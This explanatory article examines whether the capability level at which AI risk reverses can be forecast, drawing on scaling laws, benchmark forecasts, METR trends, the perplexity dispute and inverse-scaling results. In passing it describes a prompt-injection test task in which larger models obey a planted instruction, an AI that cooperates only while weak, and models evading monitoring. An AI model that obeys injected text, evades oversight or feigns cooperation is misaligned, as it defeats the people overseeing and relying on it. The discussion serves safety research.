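# Whether the capability level at which AI risk reverses can be located in advance

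## What it means for AI risk to reverse at a capability level

Some abilities of AI systems lower the risk of serious harm while they are modest and raise it once they are strong, while others do the opposite. In both cases, the effect on risk changes direction at some level of ability, and researchers disagree about whether anyone can locate that level before a model reaches it.

The disagreement matters because AI companies have to decide when to add safeguards to a model and when to hold it back. If a company knew the level in advance, it could keep building up to it and have the safeguards ready on time. Otherwise it has to guess, and it may guess too low or too high. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem for governments as an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early may entrench measures that do not work and waiting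 for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

Companies are already guessing where such levels lie. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, some developers name in advance the capabilities that would pose an intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards, such as the ability to help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic faced a decision of this kind over Mythos Preview, a model that can search software for security flaws. SecurityWeek reported that the company did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic instead gave access to selected firms and to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It reasoned that defending the world's systems might take years, while AI capabilities would advance within months.

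OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman signed on 30 November 2026, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. A lab would have to show that it had enough safeguards before moving past each limit. But Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, as Constantin noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

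### Turning point, crossing point and threshold

A capability level is how well an AI system can do a kind of task, measured on a stated scale such as a test score or the length of task it can finish. The risk contribution of a capability at a given level is how much it changes the chance or size of serious harm compared with a stated baseline, often a world without the capability.

To define the other terms, suppose a capability has six levels and risk means the expected number of serious incidents in a decade.

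| Level | Risk | Change from the level below | Risk contribution (baseline: level 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 8 | −2 | −2 |
| 2 | 7 | −1 | −3 |
| 3 | 7.5 | +0.5 | −2.5 |
| 4 | 10 | +2.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 14 | +4 | +4 |

The turning point is the level at which further gains stop lowering risk and start raising it, or the reverse. Here it is level 2. The crossing point is the level at which the capability's total contribution to risk changes sign. Here it is level 4, where risk is back to what it would be without the capability. Between these levels, people can easily talk past each other. At level 3, it is true both that the capability has made the world safer (7.5 incidents, against 10 without it) and that the latest improvement made the world more dangerous (7.5, against 7 at level 2).

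Unlike the turning point, the crossing point depends on the baseline. Bengio and colleagues define "marginal risk" as the extent to which releasing a model increases risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. If models at level 2 are already in use and serve as the baseline, a level 3 model adds half an incident and no safe range remains. Two people who disagree about whether a model has "crossed" may only be using different baselines.

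A threshold is a level that people choose as a trigger for action. It may lie above or below the true turning or crossing point, since people can choose it without knowing either. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) distinguishes thresholds set on capability from thresholds set on risk. The case for using capability is that it is easier to evaluate, though it is only "an imperfect proxy for risk". In the example, a government might decide to tolerate no more than eight incidents a decade. It would need the risk column of the table to convert that limit into a capability threshold, which would be a little above level 3.

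An observer who has seen only levels 0 to 2, with risks of 10, 8 and 7, could reasonably assume that each improvement brings half the benefit of the one before. The forecast for the next three levels is then 6.5, 6.25 and about 6.1, with risk settling towards 6 and never rising. The observer could also assume that the change goes up by one at each step, from −2 to −1, then 0, +1 and +2. That gives 7, 8 and 10, so risk reverses and returns to its starting value at level 5. Both formulas fit the three observations perfectly. An observer using the first would see no need for a threshold. An observer using the second would correctly expect risk to fall and then rise, but would put the crossing one level too late, expecting 10 incidents at level 5 when the true figure is 14.

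More precise measurement at levels 0 to 2 would not help either of them. They lack an account of why risk falls at first and what would make it rise. Engineers in older industries can often supply one. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which broke a nuclear accident down into smaller events, gave each a probability and combined these into an estimate for the whole accident. The method works when people can specify beforehand how a system could fail. The paper argues that this condition does not hold for general-purpose AI, which operates in open-ended settings.

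### Two shapes of reversal

The table shows a capability that is helpful at first and then harmful. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) gives a general reason to expect this pattern, which is that a more intelligent model can more easily avoid failures but can also more easily act destructively or serve someone malicious. For example, an office assistant that plans one step ahead may delete a folder that someone needs tomorrow. One that plans ten steps ahead sees that the deletion is irreversible and asks first. One that can plan and carry out a thousand steps could run an entire fraud if a criminal asked it to. Better planning eventually stops reducing blunders because few are left to avoid, while the damage that a capable planner can do keeps growing. In a worse case, an AI system cooperates only while it is weak, so greater intelligence makes it safer up to some point and more dangerous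 beyond it.

Software that checks drug doses in a hospital could show the opposite shape, harmful and then helpful. Suppose the staff, working alone, catch 95 of every 100 wrong doses. They ignore the software while it catches fewer than 80, so nothing changes. At 80 they start to trust it and stop checking for themselves, so 20 wrong doses reach patients instead of 5. Every improvement after that helps, and the number reaching patients falls to 10 at 90, 5 at 95, and 1 at 99. The turning point is 80 and the crossing point is 95. The turning point depends on when the staff start to trust the software, so it could be different at another hospital. Bengio and colleagues call the staff's tendency to rely on automated systems without enough scrutiny automation bias.

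Conflict can also produce this second shape. In the simple models in Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe's *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, growing investment favours attackers at first and defenders later.

Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *AI safety tax dynamics*, draws a similar curve for AI as a whole. It tracks the "safety tax", roughly how much people need to invest in safety to stay safe. He expects the tax to be low, in terms of existential risk, for systems about as smart as humans, because they would struggle to build up an independent base of power. It would then peak with mild to moderate superintelligence, when automated capabilities research is most likely to run far ahead of automated safety research. He expects it to have fallen again by strong superintelligence, because earlier systems will have worked out much of the theory of supervising and aligning smarter ones. Cotton-Barratt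 says he is "not super confident" in this, and he argues from plausibility, without measurements.

If he is right about the later part of the curve, risk may reverse more than once. It could fall as clumsy systems become competent, rise as competent ones become powerful, and then fall again. In *AI for AI safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a "sweet spot" where AI can do a great deal for safety but cannot yet disempower humanity. Carlsmith treats capability as a single line and acknowledges that this is a simplification, since real systems are uneven. Bengio and colleagues report that leading systems answer expert-level science questions but still have trouble counting the objects in a picture. It is therefore safer to speak of a model's capability level on one kind of task than of its overall level, because a model can be past the point of reversal on one task and well short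 of it on another.

### Which level, when, and for how long

Whether anyone can locate a reversal in advance is three separate questions: at which capability level the reversal happens, when models will reach that level, and whether the reversal will still happen at that level when they do. Someone can answer one of these well and another very badly.

Specifying the level requires a scale, usually a benchmark, which is a standard set of tasks on which testers score and compare AI systems. The score depends on both the model and elicitation, the work of drawing out the model's best performance. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* gives two forecasts for AI agents on each of its benchmarks, one assuming little elicitation and one assuming a lot. Elicitation includes scaffolding, which is software around a model that gives it tools, memory, repeated attempts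 or helpers. It can also include fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of data or tasks. On the invented scale, a model that scores at level 2 on its own, the safest point, might reach level 4, the crossing, with good scaffolding.

Some researchers prefer measures more closely tied to training. The simplest is training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, which developers can estimate before they begin. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposes perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a common scale that could inform shared safety standards. His counterpart at Anthropic, Kaplan (2026), replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this quantity, which he calls pretraining loss, is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as the basis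 for a limit. It describes a model after pretraining, the first stage, in which the model learns from a large body of text. It does not reflect later reinforcement learning, in which the model learns to write code and solve science problems, among other things.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. With the perplexity of the underlying base model held fixed, their scores on a broad index of capabilities still rose about half as fast as the best scores among such models (52%, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%). So a limit at a fixed perplexity would not have kept capability fixed. Ivanov is unsure whether the figure applies to the leading companies' closed models, especially if a cap on perplexity pushed developers to find their gains elsewhere.

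The date at which AI reaches a given capability level depends on the pace of progress, which changes. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates one such change to April 2024, when the best scores on the same index began rising 90% faster. A forecaster who had correctly identified a dangerous score, and expected it 38 months after that date at the old pace, would have had only 20 months to prepare. METR's Time Horizon benchmark, which tracks the length of tasks that AI agents can finish, shows a smaller acceleration of 40% in October 2024.

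Whether the level stays fixed is the hardest of the three questions, because the answer depends largely on factors outside the model. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* lists some of them: how many malicious actors there are, how able and willing they are to use a model, and how well society has prepared. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, predicts that developers will probably have to revise their capability thresholds repeatedly, because the infrastructure around AI systems is itself adapting to their growing abilities. Altman and Brockman's proposal also allows limits to loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow.

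In the invented example, suppose that better defences halve every increase in risk above level 2. The risks at levels 3, 4 and 5 become 7.25, 8.5 and 10.5. The turning point stays where it was, but the crossing point moves from level 4 to about 4.75, even though the model has not changed. Worse defences would move the crossing point to a lower level. A forecast that was accurate two years earlier would now be wrong, even though the measurements behind it were sound.

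### Three views

One view is that people can forecast the crossing from smaller models and past trends, because capability grows regularly enough to extrapolate. Kaplan's remark that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining modestly supports this view, but it doesn't establish how strength relates to risk. A second view is that nobody can locate the crossing until a model has passed it, since the behaviour that matters may be absent from every weaker system. A third, less demanding view is that testers need not know years ahead where the crossing lies, as long as their tests can detect in time that a model is getting close.

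Much of the disagreement is about questions that someone could in principle check. If tests miss a large part of what models can do, forecasts and alarms both rely on capability estimates that are too low, and the second view becomes more plausible. If attackers and defenders shift the level at which risk reverses faster than models approach it, an early forecast is of little use, and an alarm fixed at one score may go off too soon or too late. Another open question is whether a test score indicates risk at all, or only skill at the test. People who agree on all of this may still choose very different thresholds, because they disagree about whether it is worse to hold back a model that would have helped or to release one that has already passed the level at which risk reverses.

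## The view that the crossing can be forecast from smaller models and past trends

An AI company has to decide how to train its largest model before it knows how good that model will be, and a bad decision can waste a year of computing. So its researchers first train a series of small models and use the pattern in their results to predict how the large one will perform. *Scaling Laws*, an online chapter on the method, explains that the pattern is regular enough for companies to rely on it when they allocate computing. People who think the crossing is predictable want to use the same method for safety. If a forecast is reliable enough to plan a year of computing, it may also be reliable enough to show that the next model will reach a dangerous level, while there is still time to build safeguards.

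Forecasting the crossing requires predicting loss from training compute, task scores from loss, and risk from those scores. Scaling laws, the formulas that researchers fit to small models, predict loss very well and task scores with mixed success, but they do not cover risk.

### Predicting loss

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a 10% chance would have a loss of 2.30, and one that always gave it a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, which is 10 for the first model and 2 for the second.

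A common form of scaling law is

L(C) = E + a × C^(−b)

where L is the loss and C is the training compute. E is a floor that no amount of compute can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. Researchers choose E, a and b to fit the small models.

Suppose a company trains four small models, each with ten times the compute of the one before, and finds losses of 2.00, 1.80, 1.64 and 1.512. The loss drops by 0.20, 0.16 and then 0.128, each drop being four-fifths of the previous one. If that continues, the loss will approach a floor of 1.00. The four losses are 1.00, 0.80, 0.64 and 0.512 above that floor, and these distances form a straight line when plotted against compute with logarithmic scales on both axes. Extending the line by three more tenfold steps gives a distance of 0.512 × 0.8³, or about 0.26, so the company predicts a loss of 1.26 for a model with 1,000 times the compute of the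 largest one it has trained.

Real measurements are noisier than this, and the line holds only if the company trains the large model by the same recipe as the small ones. Still, OpenAI reported in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that it had used this method to accurately predict GPT-4's final loss from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It made the prediction shortly after training began, without looking at any results from the run.

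### From loss to a task score

Loss has no obvious connection to harm, so the forecaster next has to work out what a model with a given loss can do. Suppose the company gives its four small models a multiple-choice test with four options per question, so guessing scores 25%.

| Compute | Loss | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 25.0% |
| 10 | 1.80 | 25.5% |
| 100 | 1.64 | 28.6% |
| 1,000 | 1.512 | 39.8% |
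| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1.26 | about 89% |

The forecast in the last row comes from an S-shaped curve that fits the four measured scores:

score = 25 + 75 / (1 + e^((L − 1.4) / 0.08))

The curve starts at the guessing rate, climbs steeply around a loss of 1.4, and levels off near 100%. On the steep part, small errors in the predicted loss become large errors in the predicted score. At a loss of 1.40 the curve gives 62.5%, but a forecaster who was wrong about the loss by 0.05 would have predicted 51% or 74%. None of the small models scored above 40%, so the company is also guessing the upper half of the curve from the lower half.

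Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI registered predictions of how often it would solve problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The predictions were based on models that used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The prediction was very close for the 23-problem group that OpenAI published in detail, and almost as close for four of the other five. The main miss was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted. Averaging over a group helps because larger models sometimes do worse than smaller ones on a single problem. On some tasks, scores fall and then recover as models get larger, a pattern known as U-shaped scaling.

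The 15 problems that OpenAI set aside illustrate a problem with forecasting danger this way. If small models never complete a task, a forecaster has nothing to extrapolate from, and small models lack the abilities that worry people most, such as running a long cyberattack alone.

### Jumps that come from the scoring rule

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many cases of emergence, the abrupt appearance of an ability that smaller models seemed to lack, result from how researchers score the answers. Emergence would otherwise seem to rule out forecasting the crossing from smaller models.

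Suppose a correct answer is 20 tokens long, and the tester gives credit only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right 90% of the time, independently of the others, will produce a fully correct answer with probability 0.90²⁰, or about 12%. At 95% per token the figure is 36%, and at 99% it is 82%. Raising per-token accuracy from 90% to 99%, an increase of a tenth, therefore raises the score almost sevenfold. A model with 70% per-token accuracy would get fewer than one answer in 1,000 fully correct, so it would very likely score zero on a 100-question test and seem to have no ability at all.

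Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on arithmetic problems with models from the GPT-3 family. When they measured how far each answer was from the correct one, instead of marking it right or wrong, the sudden jumps became gradual improvement. When they kept the strict marking but used many more questions, the small models scored above chance. They also found that over 92% of claimed cases of emergence on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, involved two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing.

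Forecasters can therefore measure accuracy per token on small models, extend that trend, and calculate when whole answers will start to come out right. The jump can still be harmful, because many kinds of damage are also all-or-nothing. If a break-in takes 20 steps and fails when any one of them fails, an attacker whose tools improve from 90% to 99% reliability per step goes from succeeding about one time in eight to about four times in five. Risk could then rise quickly over a narrow range of capability. A forecaster would see this coming by tracking the individual steps, but probably not by tracking only completed attacks.

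*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) notes that other researchers still found sharp improvements with gradual measures, so some jumps do not seem to depend on the scoring rule. An abrupt change is still predictable if it always comes at the same point. The review describes a 2022 analysis of 34 models by Olsson and colleagues. In every model with more than one layer, the ability to pick up patterns from its input improved suddenly after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, and it reached about the same level regardless of model size. Anyone who had seen this in a small model could have predicted when it would happen in a large one. Kendiukhov also reports that loss is a better predictor than model size of when abilities appear, but using it requires having seen the ability appear in at least one model and recorded the loss at that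 point.

### Getting an early look at an ability

Charlie Snell and colleagues (2024) found a partial way around this in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*. Fine-tuning on examples of a task makes the ability appear in smaller models than it otherwise would, and using more examples makes it appear in still smaller ones. Snell and colleagues measured this shift for different numbers of examples, then extrapolated back to estimate where the ability would appear without fine-tuning. In tests on four standard language benchmarks, including school mathematics and general knowledge, they could in some cases correctly predict whether models trained with up to four times as much compute would have the ability.

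Fourfold is a short range compared with OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4, which covered a factor of 10,000 for loss and 1,000 for coding. A company that multiplied its compute by ten for its next model would be outside the range that Snell and colleagues tested. However, their method works where ordinary extrapolation fails because every model so far scores no better than chance.

Erik Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolated along a different axis, the number of prompts given to a model. A company may test a model on a few thousand prompts before release, and users may then send it billions. A response that never appeared in testing, such as instructions for making a dangerous chemical, may appear in use. For each test prompt, the researchers estimated the probability of the harmful response, even where it was tiny. The highest probability in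 the set rose regularly as they added prompts, so they could project the highest probability in a much larger set. Their projections held for up to 1,000 times as many prompts.

However, that forecast is about one finished model. It can improve the estimate of risk at the model's present capability level, but it does not give the risk at the next level, which is needed to locate the crossing.

### How large the errors are

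Forecasts of ordinary test scores can be very accurate under controlled conditions. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024), Akshita Bhagia and colleagues trained small models with about 1% of the compute used for two larger ones. They used the small models to predict the larger models' accuracy on four multiple-choice tasks to within two percentage points.

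Other researchers have found that such successes are less common than they look. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Nicholas Lourie and colleagues reanalyzed published results and found that task scores closely followed a simple scaling law only 39% of the time. In other cases, scores stayed flat, jumped, or got worse. Apparently minor changes to the experiment, such as measuring loss on different text, could change the trend completely. So a forecaster with a clean trend on one task should not assume that a dangerous task will behave the same way.

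AI agents are even harder to forecast, because their scores also depend on scaffolding. In early 2025, Apollo Research compared six ways of forecasting them. Some predicted a benchmark score directly from compute or release date, while others first predicted an intermediate measure, such as a rating based on which model's answers people prefer. The researchers tested each method by fitting it to older models and checking it against newer ones. They then forecast that by the start of 2026 the best agents would solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) gives the actual figure for the end of 2025 as 81%.

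A six-point error is respectable for a one-year forecast. But Apollo's forecast for agents with little elicitation was 54%, so changing the assumption about elicitation moved the forecast by 33 points, far more than the error. A company could predict its next model's score well and still badly misjudge what outsiders will get that model to do.

Epoch AI scored a survey in which people predicted results on several benchmarks for the end of 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo report the SWE-bench result from the same survey.

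| Benchmark | What it tests | Median forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | software problems | 88% | 81% |
| OSWorld | simple computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench | hacking challenges | 62% | 82% |

The forecasters did well overall. Their largest error was underestimating performance on hacking, which has the clearest connection of the four to a dangerous capability. An error in that direction would leave a company unprepared.

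### Trends in task length

A benchmark with a maximum score eventually stops being useful because models cannot score above 100%. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, instead measures the length of the tasks agents can complete, which has no maximum. It records how long people take to do each task, then finds the length at which an agent succeeds half the time, or 80% of the time in a stricter version. A forecaster who thought risk would reverse once agents could do a week's work alone could extend the trend in this length to one week and estimate the date.

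The date depends heavily on the doubling time. When METR first published the trend in March 2025, it estimated that the length of tasks AI models could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. More recent models improved faster, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the doubling time on the plot as four months. Over the 21 months from March 2025 to December 2026, task length would grow 8 times with a seven-month doubling time and 38 times with a four-month one.

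The UK AI Security Institute tracks the same kind of measure for hacking. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could finish unaided was doubling roughly every eight months. That was half the pace on METR's plot, so a forecaster trying to predict when models will become dangerous at hacking cannot assume that the software trend applies.

METR's update of November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America, relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that some capabilities kept improving exponentially. So recent models have kept to an exponential trend where a computer can check the result, as in coding, but did worse where the work called for judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems,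 its staff considered none of the designs useful. The second half of the update's title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. This is a problem for extrapolation, which depends most on good measurements of the most capable models.

Changes of pace also make forecasting harder. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a paper by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, combines many benchmarks into one scale, so that forecasters can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. The researchers showed that the scale can reveal a rapid acceleration. Epoch AI later checked four measures of capability for an acceleration by comparing how well different fitted curves predicted data that had not been used to fit them, and found one in three of the four measures.

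AI may now be speeding up its own progress. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) describes METR's estimate that scores on Anthropic's in-house index have improved almost twice as fast since October 2025. METR thought AI had probably caused much of the gain, but had no decisive evidence. If METR is right, forecasts based on trends from before late 2025 will date the crossing too late. Outsiders would also struggle to correct these forecasts. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

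### Trends against judgement

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd checked 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own. He reports that superforecasters (people with an excellent record of forecasting world events) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, though someone who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done quite well.

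In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also predicted a score of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, by the end of 2026, and models reached 53% a year early. Both forecasts were higher than most people's.

He gives two reasons why his forecasts were too slow. He did not know whether the faster pace that began in 2024 would last, so he often put his forecast halfway between the fast trend and the older, slower one. He also treated all percentage-point gains as equally hard. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. By the end of 2025 he had corrected both mistakes, and he says his forecasts improved.

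How much a mechanical rule might have helped forecast FrontierMath scores depends on the starting point. The rule here assumes that the odds of a correct answer, meaning the share right divided by the share wrong, grow by the same factor every year. The survey that Epoch AI scored listed two starting points, 2% and 24%, the second of which includes OpenAI's o3 model. Going from 2% to 40.7% in a year multiplies the odds by about 34, and doing so again gives 96% at the end of 2026, which is very close to what happened. From 24%, the odds only slightly more than doubled, and the same rule gives 60%.

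Both answers beat 32%, though the comparison is a little unfair to Todd, who made his forecast before the figures for the end of 2025 existed. The answers differ by 36 points only because of whether the forecaster counted one model. If the threshold for action were 80%, the company would have prepared for 2026 under one version of the rule and waited under the other.

The best-known aggressive forecast did reasonably well. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, made dozens of predictions about how fast AI would advance. Lifland and Kokotajlo, two of its authors, graded the predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July 2026, with more data, they raised this to about 75%. At that rate, something predicted to take two years would take two years and eight months. On METR's coding measure, progress was 1.04 times as fast as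 a central trajectory of their forecasting model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve they had published, because the published graph contained an error.

Over this period, people who extended the recent trend generally made better forecasts than people who expected progress to slow down. That is some support for extrapolation, but it comes from less than two years in which progress kept accelerating, and forecasts of fast progress tend to look good in such a period. People who extended the longer trend from before 2024 would also have predicted progress that was too slow, and forecasters needed judgement to choose which trend to extend.

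Another limit is that even a correct forecast of test scores may not predict what AI can do. In a December 2024 survey, over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. Todd had given this only a 7% chance of happening by December 2027. He had not expected FrontierMath scores to climb so fast, and he had also thought there might be a large gap between answering hard questions whose answers are known and finding something new. A perfect forecast of the scores would have corrected only the first mistake. Anyone forecasting a crossing faces a similar gap between a test and what it is meant to measure.

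### The dispute over perplexity

By late 2026 the leading companies were arguing about which scale to forecast on. Pachocki proposed using perplexity. Under his proposal, labs would not pass an agreed limit until their monitoring of models reached a specific milestone. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI has tracked perplexity since at least 2019. From GPT-3.5 onwards, it has measured how well models predict internal code that it keeps out of their training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

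Loss appeals to forecasters because it is the quantity that scaling laws predict best. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, observes that loss has also remained a good measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

Kaplan replied with figures that compare loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score for the finished model. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports these for OpenAI's models:

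| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss but very different abilities, because o1 and o3 had much more reinforcement learning. A loss limit set just below 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which was more capable. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet show a smaller effect of the same kind, scoring 130, 133 and 140 with nearly identical losses.

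Kaplan concludes that loss tends to put a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper bound. When a capability helps at first and harms later, a company that wants to stay short of the crossing needs an upper bound. A lower bound is more useful in the opposite case, as with the hospital software that becomes safe only once it is good enough.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Someone who forecast capability from loss alone would have missed nearly everything the models gained in that time. Mowshowitz still thinks the measure is highly useful, especially since the loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3. He also quotes the AI risk theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who objects that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.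 OpenAI could say that models began to solve open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76 because it had already built a model with that loss and seen what it could do.

A limit would also change how companies behave. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) reports Kaplan's argument that a company could adjust its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as strong, or put its effort into reinforcement learning, which the limit would not cover. Kaplan considers the second option more dangerous because it carries a greater risk of models departing from what people intend. Either response would break the relationship between loss and capability that makes loss worth forecasting.

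The companies also could not simply agree on a loss figure, because each measures loss on its own data and only the shapes of their curves are comparable. Training compute is the main alternative that outsiders can estimate, but their estimates can be far off. Faisal reports Anthropic's disclosure that it trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some of the most advanced, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, far less than outsiders had assumed. A forecaster who relied on the outside estimates would have expected such models to need much more compute than they did.

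Kaplan supports sharing loss figures, but he also wants companies to track the finished model's capability score, its ability to evade the systems that monitor it, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He wants outside auditors to work inside the labs and check the results. A company can predict loss before training starts, but it can't test whether a model can evade monitoring until it has the model.

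## The view that the crossing cannot be located before it is reached

Some researchers think nobody can test for any dangerous behaviour until a model has it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence, takes roughly this position. When MIRI announced its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, it argued that there is probably a point of no return, after which people could not correct a failure because AI would have disempowered them. Its staff say they do not know when AI development might pass that point, and that it will be harder to anticipate if AI starts doing AI research and speeds up its own progress.

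Three arguments support the view. Trends can reverse just beyond the range of the data, a system may behave well only because it is weak, and the gap between useful and dangerous may be too narrow to aim for. Someone can reject any one of these and still accept the others.

### Trends that reverse

In 2022 researchers ran a public contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, to find tasks on which language models get worse as they get larger. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) report in *Inverse Scaling* that 11 of the 99 entries won prizes. The organisers tested the entries on several families of models, trained with about 10¹⁸ to 10²³ operations.

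One winning task, Sig Figs, asks a model to round a number to a given number of significant figures. For 93786.33378597 and two significant figures, the right answer is 94000. The wrong option is 93786.33, which is rounded to two decimal places instead. Another task, Hindsight Neglect, asks whether someone was right to take a bet. In one example, David has a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of earning $5, and he happens to win. It was still a bad bet, but in all the worked examples before the question, the good bets won and the bad ones lost, so a model can learn the wrong rule that winning makes a bet good. A third, Memo Trap, asks for a famous saying with a different ending.

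In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022), Wei, Kim and colleagues gave the winning tasks to Google's PaLM model in four sizes, measured by the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model). Training the largest took about five times as much compute as training any model in the original contest.

| PaLM size | Sig Figs | Hindsight Neglect | Memo Trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 40.8% | 46.7% | 54.6% |
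| 8 billion | 37.8% | 20.0% | 33.5% |
| 62 billion | 26.8% | 44.8% | 31.0% |
| 540 billion | 59.9% | 88.3% | 40.2% |

Each model is roughly eight times the size of the one before. A forecaster with only the three smaller models would have seen the Sig Figs score drop by 3 points and then by 11. A straight line through the three scores gives 21% for the largest model. Repeating the last drop gives 16%, and letting the drops keep growing gives 8%. The largest model scored 60%, so all three methods got even the direction of change wrong.

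OpenAI's models showed a longer false trend on Hindsight Neglect. Accuracy fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and again with GPT-3.5, but GPT-4 scored 100%. McKenzie and colleagues are unsure whether GPT-4 belongs in the same series as the others. Their caution is fair, and it applies to most new models because companies rarely change only the size.

Wei and colleagues speculate that each task contains an easier "distractor" task, such as rounding to two decimal places. Small models can do neither task and more or less guess. Medium-sized models do the distractor well and so get the real question wrong. Large models can ignore the distractor. If this is right, someone who understood the task could have predicted that the score would eventually recover, but not at what model size. On Hindsight Neglect, PaLM had begun to recover by 2.9 × 10²³ operations, while McKenzie and colleagues found strong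 inverse scaling in DeepMind's models, the largest of which used about twice that. A forecaster who relied on the turning point in one family would therefore have misplaced it in the other.

Scores can also improve with scale and then get worse. In the contest's Prompt Injection task, the tester tells a model to repeat or capitalise some sentences and to ignore any instructions inside them. One of the sentences then contains an instruction, such as to forget the task and list the Seven Dwarves. The smallest models cannot repeat the sentences. Models at about 10²¹ operations can, and they perform best. Larger models do worse because they are good enough at following instructions to follow the planted one. Of the results in these experiments, this is the closest to a capability that helps and then harms, and it is a security weakness in any system that reads untrusted text. Someone who had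 tested only models below 10²¹ operations would have concluded that larger models were solving the problem.

A trend can also pass its turning point without reaching a crossing point. Wei and colleagues classify six of the 11 tasks as U-shaped, four as still getting worse with model size, and one as improving throughout. But on four of the six U-shaped tasks, including Memo Trap, the largest PaLM model still did worse than the smallest.

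As in the earlier six-level example, the same early measurements can fit very different futures. Suppose the risk at capability level x is now

R(x) = 10 − x + 3 × max(0, x − k)

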